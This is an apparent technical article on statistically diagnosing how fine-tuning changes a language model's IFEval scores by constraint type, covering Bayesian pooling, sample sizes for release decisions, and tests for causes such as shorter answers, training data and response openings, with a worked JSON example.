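A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the mean, the spread and every row together, and carries the uncertainty about each into the others. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) apply such models to AI evaluations in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend these models especially for groups with fewer than 20 data points. One of their examples compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four benchmarks in two domains, coding and reasoning. Each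 benchmark's estimate moves towards its domain's average, and each domain's estimate moves towards the model's overall average. In a breakdown of IFEval, constraint types could take the place of benchmarks, and categories could take the place of domains.

The four benchmarks have between 257 and 3,498 questions each, so pooling hardly changed the estimates, and the example is weak evidence about rows with ten questions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, reports that hierarchical models were more stable than a cluster bootstrap when the amount of data changed. Some support for pooling also comes from medicine, where clinical trials often report results for ten to 30 subgroups of patients, about as many as IFEval has constraint types. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage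 methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), evidence from identical large trials suggests that pooled estimates can predict results better than separate ones.

#### When pooling misleads

The formula assumes that no type is very different from the others. If fine-tuning destroyed one ability, pooling would discount most of the evidence as noise. With the same spread of eight points and a standard error of 18, a measured drop of 60 points on ten examples shrinks to an estimated drop of ten.

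*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) tested this problem with simulated trials in which a treatment worked for everyone except one subgroup. Separate estimates correctly identified that subgroup 51% of the time. Ridge shrinkage, which makes the same bell-curve assumption as the formula above, did so only 20% of the time. The horseshoe method, which assumes that most effects are close to the average but allows a few to be far away, did so 65% of the time. A method like the horseshoe is therefore a better choice for a developer who suspects that one instruction type may have collapsed.

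The assumed spread also needs checking. In one HiBayES example, the starting assumption is that domains differ by about 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, which is under two points at a pass rate of 80%. The example had thousands of answers, which easily outweighed this assumption, and the estimates for coding and reasoning came out at 47% and 84%. With only ten answers, the same settings would make nearly every row in a breakdown by type look alike. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the assumptions before fitting the model, which would reveal this problem.

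The table should still show the raw counts beside any pooled figures, because an extreme unpooled shift can be a sign that the bell-curve assumption is wrong. If the assumption held, a 60-point fall on ten examples would be about three standard deviations from the mean, counting both the true spread and the sampling error, and would occur about once in 400 rows. When such a row appears in a table of 25, the developer should doubt the assumption more than the fall, and read the responses. The same applies if there was a reason beforehand to expect a particular loss, as with JSON after training on plain-text emails.

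### How many prompts a release decision needs

A company that depends on JSON needs to know how often the new model will fail, and a perfect score on IFEval is less reassuring than it looks. If a model's true failure rate is f, it passes n independent prompts in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% bound, the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

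f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 17 passes out of 17, the bound is about 16%. It falls slowly as the number of prompts grows:

| Passes without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 31 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it to conclude that the true rate at which their base models reasoned in Greek was at most 0.3%, after seeing no Greek reasoning in 1,000 attempts.

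Showing a failure rate below 2% thus takes 149 prompts without a failure, or 236 if the model fails once. These have to be separate prompts, so nine variants of each of the 17 JSON prompts wouldn't justify the same conclusion, even though they total 153. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of passing all 149 prompts, so a developer who expects occasional failures needs a larger test.

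#### Setting a tolerated loss in advance

Often the old model also fails some of the time, and the question is whether the new one is much worse. Before running the benchmark, the developer can then set a tolerated loss, the largest drop in a category's score that would still be acceptable. In this one-sided equivalence test, the new model meets the requirement if the data rule out any larger drop.

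Suppose the tolerated loss for JSON is five points. On 250 prompts, the fine-tuned model loses 12 passes and gains ten, a shift of −0.8 points with a standard error of 1.9. The lower one-sided 95% bound is −3.9 points, so the model meets the requirement. On IFEval's 17 JSON prompts, one loss and one gain give a shift of zero, but the lower bound is about −14 points, so this smaller test can't support a release even though the measured shift is better.

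The number of prompts depends heavily on the margin. If fine-tuning makes no real difference and 10% of prompts flip, half in each direction, these numbers give an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss:

| Tolerated loss | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 60 |
| 5 points | about 250 |
| 2 points | about 1,550 |

Few developers can test 25 constraint types to this standard, so it makes sense to set strict limits only for the one or two categories an application depends on. Each limit should depend on the consequences of a failure. At 10,000 JSON requests a day, a two-point loss means 200 more failures a day. Those failures do little more than add a delay if the software detects broken JSON and asks the model again, but even two points may be too much if it silently drops a customer's order.

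The developer should write the limit down first, because almost any observed loss can seem tolerable to someone who wants to release the model. The developer should also set the maximum number of prompts in advance. Adding prompts after an inconclusive result and testing after each batch until the model passes makes it more likely to pass by chance. A developer who expects to check the results more than once can plan to require a stricter bound at each check.

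## Finding out why a constraint type changed

When a loss also appears on fresh prompts, the right fix depends on the cause. If the model now stops writing too early, adding a line to the prompt may be enough. If training damaged the skill itself, the developer needs different data or gentler training.

Training a model based on a wrong guess about why a constraint type changed can lower its accuracy. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes an automated system that fine-tunes a model in rounds. In one run, an agent noticed that 4% of responses hit the length limit, so it trained the model to write less, and accuracy fell. The system therefore tests an uncertain cause before training. It removes the suspected cause at inference time, for example by raising the length limit or changing the prompt, and re-scores up to 32 failed examples. It also re-runs up to 16 examples that passed,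 to check whether the change breaks them. If it suspects that the model can't do the task at all, it samples up to eight responses per prompt to see whether any pass.

The system then works on the problem whose removal fixes the most failures, which may not be the most common one. Over six tasks, the average score with this approach was 59.0%, compared with 56.9% when targeting the most frequent error. On IFEval the difference was about one prompt.

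A breakdown can't establish a cause, but it can narrow the list, because different causes should affect different rows:

| Suspected cause | Rows that should fall | Rows that should hold or rise | A test that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | Minimum lengths, highlighted sections, keywords | Maximum lengths, no commas | Split length constraints into minimums and maximums |
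| Answers in the wrong language | All capitals, all lowercase, required language, keywords | No commas, number of paragraphs | Run a language detector on the responses |
| Large changes to the weights | Most rows, and other benchmarks | Few | Retrain gently on the same data |
| Narrow training data | Types that the data contradicts | Types that the data contains | Retrain without one type |
| A new way of opening the response | JSON output, whole response in quotation marks | Closing phrase, postscript | Supply the first few words |
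| A new style | Constraints on the whole text | Titles, section labels | Ask the base model for that style |

### Shorter and longer answers

Fine-tuning on short answers can teach a model to answer everything briefly. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its average IFEval response shrank from 1,721 to 572 characters (roughly 290 to 95 words), and its IFEval score fell by 9.4 points. They suggest that the shorter responses and the lower score are connected but don't test this, and they report only the total IFEval score.

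If fine-tuning has shortened the model's responses, the model should fail more prompts that ask for at least 300 words and pass more that ask for fewer than 100. IFEval counts both under "number of words", so the losses and gains can cancel out in the score for that type. The same can happen with constraints on the number of sentences or on how often a letter or keyword appears.

The saved parameters make it possible to separate the two. In the invented breakdown, the seven gains and seven losses on "number of words" might divide like this:

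| Number of words | Support | Base | Fine-tuned | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least N | 30 | 27 | 22 | 1 | 6 |
| Fewer than N | 22 | 16 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| **All** | **52** | **43** | **43** | **7** | **7** |

Neither half is significant by itself (p = 0.125 for each). But under the length hypothesis, one half should show losses and the other gains, so one test can cover both. Fisher's exact test on the 14 flips gives p = 0.029, the probability that chance alone would separate gains from losses at least this cleanly. This counts as evidence only if the analyst planned the split before looking at the flips.

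Length can also move rows that have nothing to do with length. Suppose a model that is trying to avoid commas slips at a constant rate per word. If its responses become r times as long, then

new pass rate = old pass rate^r.

The base model in the invented example met 68.2% of its "no commas" constraints. If it wrote a third as much, as Prashant and colleagues' model did, that would rise to 88% with no improvement in skill. The fine-tuned model in the example reached 90.9%. Shorter responses could also explain why Zou's adapter gained on "no commas" and lost on "include keywords", but those rows are so small that they are consistent with almost any explanation.

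Measuring how much of a shift comes from length requires holding length fixed. This works for constraints on commas or highlighted sections, but not for "at least 300 words", where length decides the result. An easy way is to keep only the prompts where one model's response is 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other's. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this range in a study of role prompts. But if fine-tuning shortened most responses, the prompts where it didn't are unusual. A better test is to add "Write about 250 words" to every prompt without a length constraint, for both models. If the gain on commas disappears, length was probably responsible.

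Qwen3-4B's average output fell from 1,066 to 422 tokens after training. Dividing the character counts by these token counts gives 1.6 characters per token before training and 1.4 after, whereas English text usually has about four. The token counts probably include text that the character counts leave out, such as hidden reasoning. If so, training shortened the reasoning as well as the answers, and either change could have lowered the score.

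### Answers in the wrong language

Prashant and colleagues also trained the two models in their study to follow instructions in Galician, a language of north-western Spain. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's IFEval score by 25.1 points, and LoRA lowered it by 45.6. LoRA had lowered the score by only 9.1 points with the author questions and 2.1 with a set of chemistry questions.

An obvious possible cause is that the model now answers some English prompts in Galician. Those responses would fail "all capitals" and "all lowercase", whose checkers require English, and many keyword and closing-phrase constraints, while the "no commas" score should hardly change. This can't be confirmed from the published totals, but running a language detector over the saved responses could rule it out in minutes.

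The Galician results for the other model, Llama-3-8B, need more caution. All ten of its IFEval changes are multiples of 1/24, within rounding, so they may come from as few as 24 prompts.

### Gentler training on the same data

Training changes the weights in small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Large steps can damage skills that have nothing to do with the new data. Under standard smoothness assumptions, Prashant and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that one step can do:

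increase in error on old tasks ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L.

Here η is the learning rate, L is the model's current error on the training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term dominates when η is small. Their method, FINCH, keeps that term constant by making η proportional to 1/√L, so the learning rate halves when the error is four times as high. This is how it compared with other methods on the author questions:

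| Training method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, IFEval change (points) | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, IFEval change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.4 | 83.3% | −21.7 |
| Ordinary, with a small learning rate | 65.8% | +3.1 | 69.5% | −6.2 |
| Penalty for moving far from the old weights | 83.5% | −1.9 | 82.8% | −11.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.1 | 82.0% | −15.7 |
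| Average of the old and new weights | 82.5% | −37.8 | 80.8% | −50.0 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.5 | 84.3% | 0.0 |

Every method except the small learning rate taught the new facts about equally well, yet the change on IFEval ranged from a slight gain to a loss of 50 points. They all used the same data, so its content can't be the whole explanation. Across all three data sets and both models, ordinary fine-tuning lowered IFEval by an average of 19.0 points, while FINCH lowered it by 0.4.

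A developer who suspects this cause can retrain with such a schedule and repeat the breakdown by category. If the JSON score recovers and the model still learns the new material, large updates probably caused the drop. If the score stays low, the data is the more likely cause. Lowering the learning rate is a poorer test because the model may also learn less of the new task, as both models did here. Measuring response length again would also help, since the new schedule may have preserved the old length too.

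### What the training data contained

If the content of the training data caused a gain, scores should rise most for the constraint types that appear most often in it. A sensible first step is therefore to count the training prompts that ask for JSON or forbid commas. A loss is harder to explain this way, because missing examples don't change any weights. The loss has to come from examples that make the model less likely to follow the constraint, such as thousands of requests answered in plain prose.

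Training on some constraint types carries over only partly to others. The Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on checkable constraints gained 19 points on IFBench, but its score there was still less than half its IFEval score.

Training aimed at instruction following can also fail to improve it. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning*, let software agents choose the data and settings. A Qwen2.5 model scored 17.0% on IFBench before training. After training by agents that began from scratch, it scored 16.4%, averaged over three attempts, while agents with notes from earlier fine-tuning projects raised it to 24.4%. Readers can't tell from a single total whether the gain extended to constraint types outside the training data.

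#### Using the remaining errors to choose new data

Yao and colleagues ran their system on IFEval for 100 hours, starting from Qwen3.5-4B-Base. The system diagnosed errors on 82 of the prompts, and the published scores come from the other 459. Two rounds of broad instruction data raised strict prompt-level accuracy from 66.7% to 74.5%, and a third round added one more passing prompt.

In the fourth round, the system built about 23,400 examples aimed at the remaining failures, including letter counts, punctuation and capitals. It kept only answers that passed IFEval's own checkers and mixed them with 13,000 older examples, but accuracy fell. The system then went back to the third model and added the targeted examples to the whole earlier mixture of 69,900. After another round on the remaining errors, it trained the model on answers that included reasoning and self-checks, and accuracy reached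 85.2%. A final round that focused more narrowly on exact counts lowered the score to 83.0%.

Both falls came after the data was narrowed, as one would expect if practice on a few types makes a model worse at others. But this was a single run, the fourth round also used a lower learning rate, and the last fall was only ten prompts. Breaking down the fourth round's results by constraint type would test this explanation fairly directly, because if it is right, scores on the targeted types should have risen while the rest fell.

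There is also a risk of training to the test. The 82 diagnostic prompts contain about five constraints per type, so a few odd failures can determine what the system is trained on next. The system had not seen the 459 scoring prompts, but they use the same 25 types, and the same checkers filtered the training data. The 85.2% is good evidence of how the system would do on more prompts like IFEval's, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on other instructions. Any developer who trains on the lowest-scoring types and then runs IFEval again has the same problem. Testing on IFBench, or on a few newly invented types, can show whether the improvement extends beyond the original 25.

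To test whether examples of one type caused a gain, the developer can retrain without them. If the "no commas" score rises just as much when nothing in the data forbids commas, practice on that constraint didn't cause the gain.

### Reasoning training and the first words of a response

Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on mathematics and sampled 32 responses to each IFEval prompt. Its average success rate rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts with at least one success fell by 9.8 points. A second model gained 7.9 points in average success and lost 11.4 points in the share of prompts with at least one success. IFBench showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Before training, many prompts had a mix of passes and failures, but afterwards more of them passed all 32 times and more failed all 32 times.

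A constraint type's score could rise in an ordinary breakdown by category even if the model becomes almost unable to pass some of its prompts. Software that retries after a failure would then do worse on those prompts, because retrying helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. Sampling 32 responses to each of IFEval's 17 JSON prompts, or 544 responses per model, can show whether the model has lost the ability to pass a prompt or still passes it occasionally.

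Wei and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities at each position in the same text. The probabilities differed most at the first token. On IFEval, the mathematics training changed the probabilities there 24 and 28 times as much as in the middle of a response. So the training may have mostly affected how a response begins, and the rest of the response may follow from that beginning.

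Training in the opposite direction gave stronger evidence for this. Models trained on checkable constraints began to give bare answers to mathematics problems instead of working through them. Changing the opening of an answer by hand changed how often the models could find a correct solution. Each result comes from one training run.

The same intervention works for a constraint type whose score has fallen. The developer takes the failed prompts, starts each response with the first five or ten words of the base model's response, and lets the fine-tuned model continue. If most of the failures turn into passes, the fine-tuned model's new opening was causing them; otherwise, something goes wrong later in the response.

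Writing out a chain of reasoning could also do harm more directly, by drawing the model's attention away from the instructions, as earlier work cited by Wei and colleagues suggests. Switching the reasoning off is an easy way to check for this, though it barely changed Qwen3-8B's IFEval score.

### Role prompts and style

Ji and colleagues studied prompting rather than fine-tuning, but their results show how a change of style can affect whether a model follows constraints. They took real requests in which a user had given the model a role, such as "as a data scientist", and made a copy of each without the role. They added the same one to three IFEval constraints to both versions. Strict prompt-level accuracy was lower with the role than without it in all eight models, by 17.0 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30.1 points (Llama-3.3-70B).

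One request was for a regular expression (a text-search pattern) to find mentions of a German "13th month" salary, with no commas in the response. When the model had no assigned role, it gave only the expression and passed. When it was assigned the role of "analyst", it kept commas out of the expression but added an explanation that contained four. The explanation included a note that the expression had no commas "as per your instruction".

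The losses were largest for keywords, forbidden words, length and closing phrases, and smaller for titles and section labels. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the role encouraging explanation and detail, which compete with any constraint the model has to keep track of throughout the text. This is plausible for forbidden words but fits less well for closing phrases and required keywords, which the model has to produce only once. They don't give a rate for each type, so it is hard to judge how sharp the division is.

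Responses with a role were also longer, but length doesn't seem to explain the drop. Across about 33,000 constraints, the odds of success with a role were about an eighth of the odds without one (an odds ratio of 0.124), and adjusting for response length barely changed this (0.127). However, the adjustment uses one length effect for all constraint types. Longer responses make maximum lengths harder to meet and minimum lengths easier, so these effects could cancel out, as they do in the "number of words" row. But the drop also appeared in the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, whose responses grew much less.

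Fine-tuning on consultants' reports might permanently teach a model a similar style. To test whether that style lowered the scores, the developer can prompt the base model to write in it and repeat the breakdown by constraint type. If scores fall for the same types, the style is a plausible cause. If the base model adopts the style and still meets the constraints, the developer should look for another cause.

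### Steering moves categories unevenly

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while the model writes. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't change the weights. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model expresses a value such as tradition by default and when a prompt tells it to. The difference was similar for all ten values studied, which suggested that it might represent compliance with prompts in general.

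Adding the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B helped it slightly with translations that specified a person's gender, where accuracy rose from 46% to 52%. On IFEval the results were mostly worse. Han and colleagues give rates without support, but every category rate for Llama and the smallest Qwen model matches a whole number of passes on the full benchmark, so the counts are easy to recover:

| Category | Support | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, steered |
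|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 163 | 38 | 26 | 27 | 21 |
| Length | 143 | 52 | 39 | 43 | 33 |
| Format | 157 | 83 | 58 | 70 | 19 |
| Punctuation | 66 | 54 | 25 | 14 | 23 |

Llama's punctuation rate fell from 81.8% to 37.9%, a net loss of 29 constraints. That drop is significant no matter how many constraints went from failing to passing. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost most on format, and its punctuation rate rose. The same method had nearly opposite effects on punctuation in the two models, so the pattern of changes across categories can't uniquely identify a cause. A developer who finds the cause in one model will have to test it again in the next.

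The baselines are suspiciously low, though, as is the one in Zou's study. Unsteered Llama passed only 30.3% of prompts, so something in the set-up may have lowered every score and interacted with the steering. Scores for the larger Qwen2.5-7B changed little, but most of its pass rates don't correspond to a whole number of passed prompts, so they may be averages or come from a different set of prompts.

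### A worked diagnosis

In the running example, suppose the developer had fine-tuned the model on helpdesk emails, which are short, in English and in plain prose. The model's scores rose sharply on "no commas" and fell sharply on JSON output, "respond only in a given language" and "choose from these options".

The developer starts with the saved responses, which can be checked without running the model again. They are half as long as before fine-tuning. If the rate of slips per word stayed the same, halving the length would raise "no commas" from 45 passes to about 54 or 55 out of 66. The fine-tuned model has 60, so length could account for about ten of the 15 extra passes, and chance might account for the rest. The split of "number of words" into minimums and maximums also suggests that length matters. But shorter responses can't explain the change in the JSON row, because a short JSON object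 is as valid as a long one.

In the language row, the model replied in English to seven of the eight lost prompts. It could have picked up this habit from English emails, and the developer leaves that possibility for a separate test.

The fine-tuned model fails 11 JSON prompts. For nine of them it writes an ordinary email beginning "Hi there", with no JSON, and for the other two it writes JSON with a missing bracket. Either the model can still write JSON but starts as if it were writing an email, or training damaged its ability to write JSON and it falls back on prose. To find out which, the developer can supply "{" as the first character and let the model continue. Most of the failures should disappear if the model can still write JSON; otherwise, it should produce broken JSON.

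With the bracket supplied, nine of the 11 failures pass, and the six prompts that had passed before still do. For a fair comparison, the base model should get the bracket too, and with it the base model improves from 14 to 16 out of 17. The gap between the models shrinks from eight prompts to one.

So far, all the evidence comes from the prompts that suggested the idea. The developer therefore writes 60 new JSON prompts, enough for a better than 80% chance of detecting a 25-point fall if 30% of prompts go from pass to fail and 5% go from fail to pass. Before running them, the developer predicts in writing that the fine-tuned model will do worse than the base model and that supplying the bracket to both will remove at least half of the gap.

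| 60 new JSON prompts | Base | Fine-tuned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the whole response | 51 | 30 | −35 |
| Response starts with "{" | 55 | 52 | −5 |

Both predictions hold. The loss is smaller than the original 47 points, as expected for a row that stood out partly by luck. If the gap had stayed near 35 points with the bracket in place, the developer would have had to drop the explanation, however well it fitted the first 17 prompts.

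The company can now have its software supply the bracket whenever it needs JSON, with no retraining. Adding JSON examples to the training data would probably restore the row's score too, but that would happen under either explanation, so the developer would learn little about the cause. To find out whether the greetings in the emails created the habit, the developer can delete the greetings, retrain with several seeds and run the 60 prompts again.
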